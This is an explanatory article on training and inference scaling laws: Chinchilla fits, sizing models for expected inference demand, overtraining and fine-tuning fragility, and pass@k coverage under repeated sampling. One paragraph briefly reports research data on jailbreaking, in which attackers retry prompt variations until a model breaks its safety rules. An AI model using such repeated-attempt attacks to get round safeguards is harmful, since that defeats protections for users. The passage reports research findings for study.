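# Compute-optimal scaling laws for training and inference: why they differ and what the trade-off curves show

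## Why inference changes the compute-optimal question

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next *token* of a text from the tokens before it. A token is a piece of text about three-quarters of an English word long. The network's *parameters* are its adjustable numbers, from around a hundred million in a small model to a trillion or more in a large one. Developers train a model once, running a large body of text through it and adjusting the parameters to improve its predictions. Running the trained model afterward is called *inference*. Both stages take computing power, or *compute*, usually measured in FLOPs. A FLOP is a floating-point operation, meaning one addition or one multiplication. Because the counts are so large, researchers compare them in *orders of magnitude*, or factors of ten. A difference of 1.5 orders is a factor of about 32.

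A developer with a fixed training budget can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot. *Scaling laws*, formulas that researchers fit to the results of many small training runs, predict which choice gives the better model. A choice is *compute-optimal* if it gives the best result for a fixed amount of compute, or uses the least compute for a fixed result. The best-known scaling law, from 2022, counts only training compute. It leaves out how often people will run the finished model and how many attempts the model will make at each problem, both of which can greatly change which choice is compute-optimal.

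### The optimum when only training counts

The cost side is simple arithmetic, which Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, set out in an appendix to the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. Passing one token through the network takes one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, so 2 FLOP per parameter. This is a *forward pass*. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and costs about twice as much again. With N parameters and D training tokens, that makes

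training compute ≈ 6ND.

GPT-3 had 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, which gives 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. The approximation leaves out attention, the operation that relates each token to the earlier ones, which was typically under 10% of the total for the models in that appendix. Some newer models, called mixture-of-experts models, use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and for these N is the number of active parameters. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, lists Trinity Large with 400 billion parameters but an N of 13 billion.

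On the quality side, scaling laws predict *loss*. For each token in a text, take the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and take minus its logarithm. The average of these numbers is the loss, and lower is better. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted the results with

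L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss an ideal predictor would still have, because text is partly unpredictable. The size term A/N^α is the added loss from having too few parameters to represent all the patterns in the language. The data term B/D^β is the added loss from training on a limited amount of text. E, A, B, α and β are all fitted. People usually call this formula the Chinchilla law, after the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test it.

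The optimum follows in a few lines. Fix the budget C = 6ND, so that making the model 1% larger means training it on about 1% less text. The size term then shrinks by α percent and the data term grows by β percent. At the best split the gain and the loss cancel:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

So N^α must grow in proportion to D^β. Combine that with the fact that N × D is proportional to C, and

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β)).

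If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half, so a hundred times more compute should go into a model ten times larger, trained on ten times more text. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that if α and β differ, the quantity whose penalty falls more slowly should grow faster. In practice α and β are close. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent for N by three methods and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. An influential 2020 analysis by Kaplan and colleagues had put it at 0.73, which is one reason the large models of 2020 and 2021 had so many parameters and so little training text.

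The fitted constants also set the ratio of training tokens to parameters at about 20 to 1. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, or about one token per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher scored 60.0%.

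One can see where Gopher went wrong by putting both models into the formula. The coefficients in the original paper were unreliable (taken literally they imply about 70 tokens per parameter), so the ones to use here are from Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, who refitted the law to data they recovered from a figure and got back to about 20:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

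For Gopher, the size term is 0.05 and the data term is 0.13, so nearly three-quarters of its avoidable loss came from too little text. For Chinchilla, the two terms are almost equal, at 0.081 and 0.075, and the total loss falls from 2.00 to 1.97. That drop is a small share of the total but a larger share of the avoidable loss, because most of the total is the floor E, which no model can remove.

The ratio of twenty is only a rule of thumb. The best ratio depends on the fitted exponents, which differ between datasets and training set-ups, as *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) notes. In *Skaling*, a study from Meta, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) also found that the formula is accurate where N and D are roughly balanced, but has errors of several percent where they are most lopsided. These errors arise because the formula treats the two penalties as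 independent, while in their data increasing N and D together helps more than the formula allows. Their corrected version keeps the same algebraic rule for the optimum, but with different fitted constants. The errors matter here because a developer who takes inference into account will usually end up near one of the lopsided extremes.

### Three quantities called inference compute

"Inference compute" can mean any of three things, and they differ by many orders of magnitude.

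The smallest unit of inference is one forward pass, which processes a single token and takes about 2N FLOP for a model with N parameters. For GPT-3 that is 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, give a rule of thumb that this number is close to the square root of the training compute, with a lot of scatter. The Chinchilla optimum more or less implies this. With 20 tokens per parameter, training takes 6 × N × 20N = 120N² FLOP, so both N and the compute for a forward pass grow as the square root of training compute. A hundredfold increase in training compute therefore raises the compute per token only tenfold.

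The next budget is the compute allowed for each question. A model has to process many tokens to write an answer, and it may write many answers. This budget grows when a model reasons at length before replying, or when a program draws a hundred candidate solutions and tests them all.

Lifetime inference compute is the total compute used to run a model over its whole period of use. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, define it as 2N times the total number of input and output tokens across all requests.

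| Quantity | Formula | GPT-3 example | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One forward pass | 2N | one token | 3.5 × 10¹¹ |
| Budget per question | 2N × tokens per answer × answers | 100 answers of 500 tokens | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ |
| Lifetime inference | 2N × all tokens processed | 900 billion tokens | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Training, for comparison | 6ND | 300 billion tokens | 3.1 × 10²³ |

The last two rows match by construction. Training takes 6N FLOPs per token and inference takes 2N, so lifetime inference compute overtakes training compute once a model has processed three times as many tokens in use as in training, whatever its size. For GPT-3 that is 900 billion tokens, or 300 days at three billion tokens a day. Sardana and colleagues, citing sources from 2021 and 2022, put demand for popular models at billions of tokens a day, and Villalobos and Atkinson wrote in 2023 that lifetime inference compute often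 greatly exceeds training compute.

A claim such as "inference is a trillion times cheaper than training" can therefore be true of a forward pass while lifetime inference is the larger bill. It is worth checking which quantity a claim is about before arguing with it. (All of these are also counts of arithmetic, and the real price of inference depends on memory too.)

### Why the best choice moves

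**A model is trained once but uses compute every time it runs.** Hoffmann and colleagues minimised loss for a given training budget and left inference out of the calculation. They noted that Chinchilla, being four times smaller than Gopher, also needed much less compute to run, but this was a side benefit. Sardana and colleagues instead fix the loss that the model must reach and minimise total compute, which is 6ND FLOPs for training plus 2N for every token processed at inference.

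Including inference compute always favours a model at least slightly smaller than Chinchilla's rule recommends. The training-only optimum minimises training compute for a given loss, and the curve is flat there, so a slightly smaller model needs almost no extra training compute. Inference compute per token, however, falls in direct proportion to model size N. Under Besiroglu and colleagues' version of the law, matching Chinchilla's loss with 50 billion parameters instead of 70 billion takes about 2.1 trillion training tokens. This raises training compute by 6% but cuts inference compute per token by 29%, so the savings offset the extra training compute after roughly 0.9 trillion tokens served. However, a developer must choose N and the number of training tokens D before training, when future demand is still a guess.

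Developers have moved far towards *overtraining*, which means training on more tokens per parameter than the training-only optimum. Sardana and colleagues note that Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter for the 8-billion-parameter version. The developers of the first Llama models had cited the lower running cost of small models as an inspiration for the series. The ratio has risen for larger models too. The *training tokens per parameter* data table from the research organisation Epoch AI lists Llama 2 70B at 29 in July 2023 and Llama 3 70B at 214 nine months later. In August 2025, a summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put recent models with downloadable parameters at 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. The most extreme example in *ÜberWeb* is Qwen3-1.7B, which was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or about 21,000 per parameter.

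Training scaling laws predict average loss, but users want solved problems. Loss is a decent guide to what a model can do in one attempt. Across the 47 models that Sardana and colleagues trained, average scores on a broad set of tests tracked it closely. Loss is a poor guide to what happens with a hundred attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, known as pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. This is nonlinear in p, so the benefit of extra inference compute depends heavily on how often the model already solves the problem. If it succeeds 1% of the time, a hundred attempts raise the chance of at least one success to 63%. If it succeeds once in ten thousand tries, they raise the chance only to 1%, and if it already succeeds nine times in ten, there is little left to gain.

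The Chinchilla law leaves all of this out because L depends on N and D, not k. Researchers judge pretraining by a smooth average but repeated sampling by whether any answer was correct, and it isn't obvious which of the two a combined law should predict. This mismatch is central to *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026). Zhao says the calculation also depends almost entirely on two assumptions. The attempts must be independent, so that the model doesn't make the same mistake every time, and there must be a way to recognise the right answer. Unit tests do that for code, but there may be no equivalent for an essay.

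Model size affects both training compute and inference compute. Suppose the budget per question is 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each token position in the answer. That is enough for one forward pass of a 70-billion-parameter model or ten of a 7-billion-parameter model. The choice is then between one good attempt and ten weaker ones. Which is better depends on how much weaker the small model's attempts are, and that depends on how long the developer trained it. The number of training tokens D affects only training compute, so extra training text improves every later attempt without increasing the compute each one uses.

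This is why it doesn't work to choose a model with a training scaling law first and then decide how to use it. Roberts and colleagues observe that research had nonetheless developed this way, with training studies that stop when the model is finished and sampling studies that take the finished model as given. Neither kind of study can find a combination such as a much smaller model, trained far longer and sampled many times, even if it outperforms every alternative that uses the same total compute.

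Heavy use pushes developers to reduce the compute needed for each answer, but some questions still justify more. Training improves the answer to every future question, while inference compute improves one answer at a time and can go where it is most useful, as Zhao notes. A company with a billion routine requests has a strong reason to shrink the model, while a mathematician with one hard theorem and a proof checker may do better to let the same model run for a week. Villalobos and Atkinson expected cheap versions of a model to be sold widely, with more capable, more expensive ways of running it available to a few users.

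Anyone who has to split compute between training and inference, or to judge someone else's claim about the split, meets roughly these decisions, in this order:

1. How large a model to train, and on how much text, given the expected usage.
2. How far extra attempts will raise the success rate.
3. How to spend a fixed budget on a single question.
4. How to set N, D and k together, when all three are still open.
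5. What the inference will really cost on actual hardware.
6. How much extra inference compute it takes to replace a factor of ten in training compute, how far that exchange can go, and whether reasoning models have changed it.
7. Whether an exchange measured on one kind of task holds for another.
8. How much weight a forecast can put on it.

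## Choosing model size when expected usage is known

A developer who knows how good a model must be, and roughly how much people will use it, can calculate how large to make it. Sardana and colleagues do this by finding the N and D that reach the target loss with the least total compute:

total compute = 6ND + 2NT.

T is the number of tokens that the model will process over its lifetime, which the developer has to forecast before training.

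### Balancing size against data

Take a model that already reaches the target loss. Making it 1% smaller cuts all of its compute by 1%, training and inference alike, and raises the loss by 1% of αA/N^α. Training it on 1% more text adds 1% to the training compute only, and lowers the loss by 1% of βB/D^β. At the best combination the developer can't save anything by trading one for the other, which means that

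(αA/N^α) ÷ (βB/D^β) = total compute ÷ training compute = 1 + T/3D.

If T is zero, this is the Chinchilla condition. If inference will take as much compute as training, the ratio on the left should be 2, so the developer should accept a bigger penalty for small model size and make up for it by training on more text.

Unlike the training-only condition, this one can't be solved for N and D by algebra. Substituting it into the loss formula leaves an equation with D raised to two different fractional powers, about −0.28 and −1.28, which has no general algebraic solution. Sardana and colleagues solved it numerically with Newton's method, which starts from a guess and repeatedly corrects it using the slope of the curve. They also assumed that two models with the same loss will get the same amount of use, but they note that the smaller one may get more in practice because it can answer faster.

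In Sardana and colleagues' main example, a developer expects to serve 2 trillion tokens and wants "13B quality", meaning the loss that a 13-billion-parameter model reaches when model size and training data are balanced to minimize training compute alone. With Hoffmann and colleagues' coefficients (A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.3392, β = 0.2849), the 13B model needs 0.62 trillion training tokens. Training takes 4.8 × 10²² FLOP and inference 5.2 × 10²², for a total of 1.0 × 10²³. A 7B model reaches the same loss after 1.33 trillion tokens. Its training takes more compute, 5.6 × 10²² FLOP, but its inference takes only 2.8 × 10²², so the total is 8.4 × 10²², about 16% less. Sardana and colleagues report 17% because they use slightly different exponents. The exact optimum is about 7.1 billion parameters.

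In this example, even a large error in the usage forecast would do little harm. The smaller model takes an extra 7.7 × 10²¹ FLOP to train but saves 1.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP on every token served, so it uses less compute overall after 0.64 trillion tokens, a third of the expected demand. If nobody ever used it, the developer would have spent 16% more training compute than necessary.

Under this law, the percentage saved depends only on the ratio of expected demand to the training tokens of the Chinchilla-style model of the same quality. Five of Sardana and colleagues' cases, ordered by that ratio, show how the saving grows.

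| Target quality | Chinchilla-style training tokens | Expected demand | Demand ÷ training tokens | Best model | Its training tokens | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 276 billion | 200 billion | 0.7 | 5.4B | 367 billion | 2.6% |
| 13B | 577 billion | 1 trillion | 1.7 | 8.3B | 967 billion | 8.5% |
| 70B | 4.26 trillion | 10 trillion | 2.3 | 41.6B | 7.92 trillion | 12% |
| 30B | 1.56 trillion | 5 trillion | 3.2 | 16.4B | 3.27 trillion | 16% |
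| 30B | 1.56 trillion | 10 trillion | 6.4 | 13.6B | 4.43 trillion | 28% |

In the last row the best model is less than half the size of the Chinchilla-style one and trains on 2.84 times as much text, or about 330 tokens per parameter. The 70B model, with the same 10 trillion tokens of demand, saves much less because it already trains on a lot more text. At the low end the adjustment hardly matters. With 100 billion tokens of demand and 7B quality, the best model has 6 billion parameters and saves under 1%. (Sardana and colleagues' dollar-cost version favours smaller models still, since hardware runs less efficiently during inference.)

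### How far the answer depends on the coefficients

Repeating the 13B calculation with the exponents printed in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper, 0.34 and 0.28, gives quite different numbers. Besiroglu and colleagues found the unrounded values, 0.3392 and 0.2849, in comments in the paper's source files. Rounding the data exponent inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Loss falls so slowly with data that a 13% change in that term corresponds to a change of over 50% in the number of tokens.

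| Coefficients | Tokens for 13B | Tokens for 7B | Total compute, 13B | Total compute, 7B | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded (0.34, 0.28) | 0.99 trillion | 2.13 trillion | 1.29 × 10²³ | 1.18 × 10²³ | 9% |
| Sardana and colleagues' appendix (0.336, 0.283) | 0.58 trillion | 1.24 trillion | 9.7 × 10²² | 8.0 × 10²² | 17% |
| Unrounded (0.3392, 0.2849) | 0.62 trillion | 1.33 trillion | 1.00 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²² | 16% |
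| Besiroglu and colleagues' refit (0.3478, 0.3658) | 0.26 trillion | 0.58 trillion | 7.2 × 10²² | 5.2 × 10²² | 28% |

"13B quality" is a slightly different loss in each row because each set of coefficients gives a different optimum for a 13B model. The 7B model is the better choice in all four rows, but the saving ranges from 9% to 28%.

The last row is most likely to be right for the original Chinchilla data. Even unrounded, Hoffmann and colleagues' coefficients fit those data worse than the refit does, because their fitting program stopped too early. They had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the values small enough to meet the program's stopping criterion before it had found the best fit. The same fault made their confidence intervals far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such narrow intervals would have required some 600,000 training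 runs, but Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500. The refit's exponents each have a standard error of 0.02, so a developer could reasonably run the calculation across that range before choosing a model size.

The rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter is more robust than the scaling law's individual coefficients. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in the Chinchilla paper differ by up to 15.2% from those implied by the architectures it describes. They refitted the law with three versions of the counts, and the best ratio stayed close to 20 each time. Deliberately multiplying every count by the same factor changed the best ratio but kept it constant across compute budgets, while adding a fixed number to every count made the ratio rise or fall with the budget. This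 trend can appear in practice when researchers disagree about whether to count the parameters that turn tokens into vectors, which make up a larger share of a small model.

That result is reassuring about training-only sizing, but less so for a developer who expects heavy use. Hoffmann and colleagues' runs almost all had fewer than about 100 training tokens per parameter, and the inference-adjusted optimum is often well above that, so refitting the same runs can't show what happens there. This problem is common. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) tested whether 24 published designs included enough different ratios to support their extrapolations. Thirteen failed, including three that used only one ratio.

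### What happens at extreme ratios

Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, using each piece of text only once. As the ratio of tokens to parameters increased, loss kept falling with no sign of levelling off, and average scores on their tests kept rising. They also plotted loss against training compute for each ratio. The lines for 20 to 500 tokens per parameter were nearly parallel, so extra compute reduced loss at a similar rate whether the model was near the Chinchilla ratio or far past it.

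However, only four of the 47 runs used more than 500 tokens per parameter, all of them on the two smallest models, and only the 150-million-parameter model went above 1,000. The 6-billion-parameter model had a single run, at 20 tokens per parameter.

They then fitted the Chinchilla formula to their own data several times, first using only runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter and then adding longer ones. The fitted curves became flatter as longer runs were added. The first fit predicts that increasing the training data from 100 billion to 10 trillion tokens will lower the loss by about 0.43, while the fit to all the runs predicts about 0.21. A developer who relies on the first fit will therefore overestimate the benefit of extra data by roughly a factor of two and choose a model too small to reach the target loss with the planned training.

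Even the fit to all the data failed to match the long runs of the 150-million-parameter model, so the formula itself may be at fault. Videau and colleagues have a candidate explanation. Their corrected law raises the sum of the two penalties to a power k:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k.

When k = 1, the formula is the Chinchilla law. Fits to the two main sets of runs gave values of k between 0.31 and 0.45. When k is below 1, a large size penalty weakens the effect of reducing the data penalty, so a small model gains less from extra text than a large one does. For runs longer than any used in the fit, the correction cut the average error in predicted loss from 1.98% to 0.88% on one set and from 1.44% to 0.58% on the other. On the original Chinchilla measurements, k was much closer to 1, so the size of the effect seems to depend on the data.

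An error of just 1% in the predicted loss can eliminate the saving from using a smaller model. In the 13B example, 1% of the loss is 0.02, and lowering the 7B model's loss by another 0.02 would take about 70% more training text, bringing the total to about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, more than the 13B model needs. A developer planning a heavily overtrained model would therefore benefit from first training a few small models at the intended ratio.

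### Is there a smallest workable size?

The model can shrink only so far, and there is some dispute about the limit. In *Go smol or go home*, De Vries (2023) used the Chinchilla law to calculate how much extra training compute a smaller model needs to reach the same loss. The answer depends only on the fraction by which the model shrinks, not on the compute budget. A year later, the blog Educating Silicon repeated the calculation with Besiroglu and colleagues' refit of the law.

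| Size relative to the training-only optimum | Extra training compute, original coefficients | Extra training compute, refit |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2.8% | 3% |
| 50% | 20% | 26% |
| 30% | about 100% | 166% |
| 25% | 188% | 362% |
| 20% | about 430% | about 1,440% |

De Vries called the area around 30% the "critical model size" and wrote that shrinking the model further would be nearly impossible. Sardana and colleagues took this as a claim that models below that size stop improving. None of their models stopped improving, so they reported no evidence for the claim.

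The two sides disagree less than it seems. De Vries also described the critical size as a region of diminishing returns rather than a hard threshold, and the table supports this. Sardana and colleagues' evidence doesn't quite answer the question. In the Chinchilla law, a model's loss keeps falling as the training text grows, but it approaches a limit of E + A/N^α, which depends on the model's size. If that limit is at or above the target loss, no amount of text will get the model to the target. The limit equals the target when the model is (β/(α+β))^(1/α) of the compute-optimal size for that loss, which is about 10% with the original coefficients and 15% with the refit.

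So a falling loss curve rules out saturation, and later work provides more evidence of that kind. In *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026), a 238-million-parameter model improved from a perplexity of 14.65 to 12.15 when its training text grew from 12.5 billion to 100 billion tokens. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. A direct comparison in which a model at, say, 20% of the optimal size matches the larger one would settle the matter. Under the refit, such a match takes about 7,700 tokens per parameter, and only one of Sardana and colleagues' 47 runs used that many.

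In practice, cost limits how far a developer can shrink a model well before the floor does. Under the refit, going from 50% of the optimal size to 30% cuts inference compute by 40% and roughly doubles training compute. Going from 25% to 20% cuts inference compute by only 20% and more than triples training compute. Very high demand can justify the first reduction, but few models will see enough demand to justify the second.

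### How far developers go in practice

*Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) gives the ratios for 257 base models whose developers published both numbers.

| Type of model | Median training tokens per parameter |
|---|---|
| Under 1 billion parameters | about 6,800 |
| 1 to 10 billion | 1,040 |
| 10 to 100 billion | 210 |
| Mixture-of-experts | 1,640 per active parameter |

Developers train smaller models further past 20 tokens per parameter. Olmo 3 7B trained on 6 trillion tokens, or about 860 per parameter, while Epoch AI lists Qwen2-72B at 96 and Nemotron-4 340B at 26. The usual explanation is demand for inference. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* describes how ChatGPT's success brought providers far more demand for inference than they had probably expected, and how training compute could then grow without the model growing.

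Sardana and colleagues' condition can be solved for the lifetime demand that a given ratio of tokens to parameters implies. A 7B model at the median of 1,040 tokens per parameter trains on 7.3 trillion tokens. That would be the best choice for a lifetime demand of about 33 trillion tokens with the unrounded original coefficients, or 70 trillion with the refit. At 100 billion tokens a day, reaching that demand would take one to two years. The biggest services may well reach it, but it's hard to believe that every developer in the sample expected so much traffic.

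Other motives probably account for the rest. Small models fit on phones and on the graphics cards that most researchers have, and de Vries gave both ease of use and lower inference compute as reasons to train them. A developer with a fixed memory limit doesn't choose N and will keep training until the improvement is no longer worth the compute. Roberts and colleagues add a separate argument for overtraining models that will make many attempts at each question. A high ratio is therefore weak evidence of how much inference a developer expected.

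### Overtrained models and fine-tuning

The calculations so far measure quality by the base model's loss, right after its main training. Users rarely interact with that model, because developers first *fine-tune* it by training it further on a narrower set of examples, such as instructions with good answers. If long training makes a model respond worse to fine-tuning, two base models with equal loss will not be equally good once fine-tuned, and the calculations are wrong to treat them as equivalent.

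Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that longer pretraining can make a model worse after fine-tuning. They compared copies of OLMo-1B, an open model whose developers published versions saved at many points during training. The base model improved steadily up to 3 trillion tokens. But after instruction fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token copy scored up to 3% worse than the 2.3-trillion-token copy on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2% worse on a set of science questions. Overall, it did about as well as a copy trained on half as much text. The researchers call this effect *catastrophic overtraining*.

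To find the cause, they trained much smaller models, of 15 to 90 million parameters, on between 4 and 128 billion tokens, and added random noise to the trained parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage to models trained for longer. Early in training, the base model improves faster than its sensitivity to noise grows. Later, the sensitivity grows faster, so performance after adding noise first rises with longer training and then falls. Fine-tuning had a similar effect. A lower *learning rate*, which makes each adjustment to the parameters smaller, reduced the damage but also limited how much the model could learn. Even after they tuned the learning rate for each model, longer training before fine-tuning eventually worsened performance on ordinary web text in four of six fine-tuning tasks, and on the fine-tuning task itself in two.

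In OLMo-1B, the harm appeared beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 2,500 per parameter. A 7B OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens showed no such effect, but it saw only about 430 tokens per parameter, so this result doesn't rule out the harm in larger models. The median model under 1 billion parameters is trained on well over 2,500 tokens per parameter, while the median model between 1 and 10 billion is trained on far fewer.

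The number of training tokens may not be the main cause, though. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, so the copies of OLMo-1B that had seen the most text also had the lowest learning rates. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) separated the two effects using SmolLM3-3B, whose developers kept the learning rate constant for most of training and lowered it only at the end. The model's sensitivity to disturbance stayed flat during the constant phase and rose sharply once the learning rate fell, and the loss of general ability from fine-tuning jumped at the same point. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation, and most of their experiments used models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. The learning rate also can't be the only cause, because every model in Springer and colleagues' small-model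 experiments finished with a learning rate of zero, yet the ones with more training were more fragile. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) also reports that fine-tuning OLMo on school mathematics problems became less stable in later copies of the model.

Developers can probably avoid some of the harm while still using small models. Rofin and colleagues recommend fine-tuning at the lowest learning rate that still lets the model learn the task, and a shorter or gentler reduction of the learning rate at the end of the main training. In *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models by either moving gradually from the original training objective to the new one or mixing a fixed share of the original text into the fine-tuning data. Both methods reduced the damage from overtraining compared with an abrupt switch, and the models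 still performed well on the new task.

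## Estimating what repeated sampling gains

Once a model is trained, the next decision is how many attempts to give it at each problem. The benefit of extra attempts depends on how often the model solves each problem, and a benchmark's overall accuracy leaves out most of that information.

### From one problem to a benchmark

If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Independence is a safe assumption when a program sends the model the same prompt k times and no attempt can see the others. The formula still holds when a model makes the same mistake nearly every time, but p is then very small for that problem.

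A benchmark's pass@k is the average of this quantity over its problems. Researchers also call it *coverage*, because it is the expected share of problems for which at least one of the k answers is correct. Putting the benchmark's average p into the formula as a shortcut can give a badly wrong result.

If a model has a chance of p = 0.5 per attempt on half of a benchmark's problems and p = 0.001 on the other half, then after 100 attempts per problem it will almost certainly have solved the easy half but will have only a 9.5% chance of having solved each hard problem. Coverage is therefore about 55%. Using the average p of 0.25 for every problem would predict nearly 100%. The average gives an even larger error in the compute needed, predicting that 90% coverage takes 8 attempts per problem when it takes about 1,600.

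Using the average success rate always overestimates coverage when problems vary in difficulty, because each equal increase in p adds less to pass@k than the one before. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model from 2024, has an average success rate of 27% per attempt on 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. That average predicts 96% coverage after ten attempts, but the success rates measured on each problem give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

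Measuring pass@k needs some care too. Drawing exactly k answers per problem and checking for a success gives a noisy estimate. The standard method is to draw a larger number n, count the s correct answers, and work out what share of all possible groups of k contain at least one of them:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With one correct answer out of ten, half of all groups of five contain it, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%. Putting s/n = 0.1 into the simple formula gives 41%, and on average that method comes out too low. The better estimate only works for k up to n, however, so anyone who wants to know about 10,000 attempts has to draw 10,000 answers per problem or extrapolate.

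### What many attempts achieved in 2024

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct 10,000 times per problem on four benchmarks: GSM8K (school word problems), MATH, MiniF2F-MATH (formal proofs that a program can check) and CodeContests (competitive programming). On a fifth, SWE-bench Lite, where models have to fix real bugs in software projects, the researchers ran DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct 250 times per bug because attempts are long. They also tested smaller and weaker models on MATH and CodeContests, and some of these gained the most from repeated sampling.

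| Benchmark | Model | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
| MATH | Pythia-160M | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |
| CodeContests | Gemma-2B | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |

The best single-attempt system on SWE-bench Lite at the time, which combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 43%. On all five benchmarks, the weaker models overtook a single attempt by GPT-4o when given enough attempts. But eight Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, solved no CodeContests problems in 10,000 attempts at each.

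Brown and colleagues also found some regularity in the curves. For most models and tasks, coverage c followed

log c ≈ ak^b,

with a and b fitted separately for each model and benchmark. (Both are negative, so c rises towards 1.) The fit was looser than those of training scaling laws, and it was poor for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the formal proofs. Within one model family, the curves had much the same shape on a logarithmic scale and differed mainly in where they started. If one model needs ten times as many attempts to go from 20% to 40% coverage, its siblings need roughly ten times as many too.

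### Where the power law comes from

When coverage is high, −log c is nearly the same as the share of problems still unsolved, so Brown and colleagues' fit means that this share falls as a *power law*, with each tenfold increase in k dividing it by the same factor. This is odd because the chance of having no correct answer on a single problem is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. With p = 0.1, every 22 extra attempts divide it by ten. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked this on the Pythia models' MATH results and found that performance on each problem improved exponentially, even though performance on the benchmark as a whole did not.

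Very hard problems explain the difference. After 1,000 attempts, a problem with p = 1% is almost certain to be solved, while one with p = 0.01% has a 90% chance of remaining unsolved. The unsolved share after k attempts is therefore roughly the share of problems with p below 1/k. Increasing k lowers that threshold, and the gain in coverage depends on how many problems lie between the old threshold and the new one.

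To make this exact, let f(p) be the density of problems at each success rate, and suppose that near zero it behaves like Cp^(b−1), for some constants C and b. For small p, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), so the unsolved share is

∫ Cp^(b−1) e^(−kp) dp = C Γ(b) k^(−b),

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is just a number once b is fixed. Adding up many exponentials, with the right mix of very slow ones, gives a power law with exponent b. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, under mild conditions: if coverage follows a power law, the density of problems near zero must have this form.

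The exponent b measures how quickly extra attempts reduce the number of unsolved problems. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, b is 1, and ten times as many attempts leave a tenth as many problems unsolved. If many more problems have success rates near zero, so that b is 0.3, ten times as many attempts only halve the number unsolved.

This also explains the exceptions to the power law. Schaeffer and colleagues analyzed data on *jailbreaking*, where an attacker tries many variations of a prompt to get a model to break its safety rules. Most models followed a power law, but attacks on Llama 3 8B succeeded faster than any power law allows. Every harmful request in the test worked within the permitted number of tries, so there were no very hard cases to slow the average down. If p is exactly zero on some problems, coverage levels off below 100%, however many attempts the model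 gets. A finite benchmark also has a hardest problem, so even a power law that fits well must stop holding after enough attempts.

### Predicting many attempts from few

Small samples give the least information about the hard problems, which control coverage at large k. After 20 attempts each, a problem with p = 1% and one with p = 0.01% will usually look the same, with no successes on either. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) tried to extrapolate from samples like these in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*.

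A common approach is to estimate pass@k for small k, plot its logarithm against log k, and extend a straight line. Kazdan and colleagues object that all the points on the plot come from the same answers and have different amounts of noise, which breaks the assumptions of ordinary regression. The power law may also not hold at small k. In their tests, the extended lines often predicted success rates above 100%.

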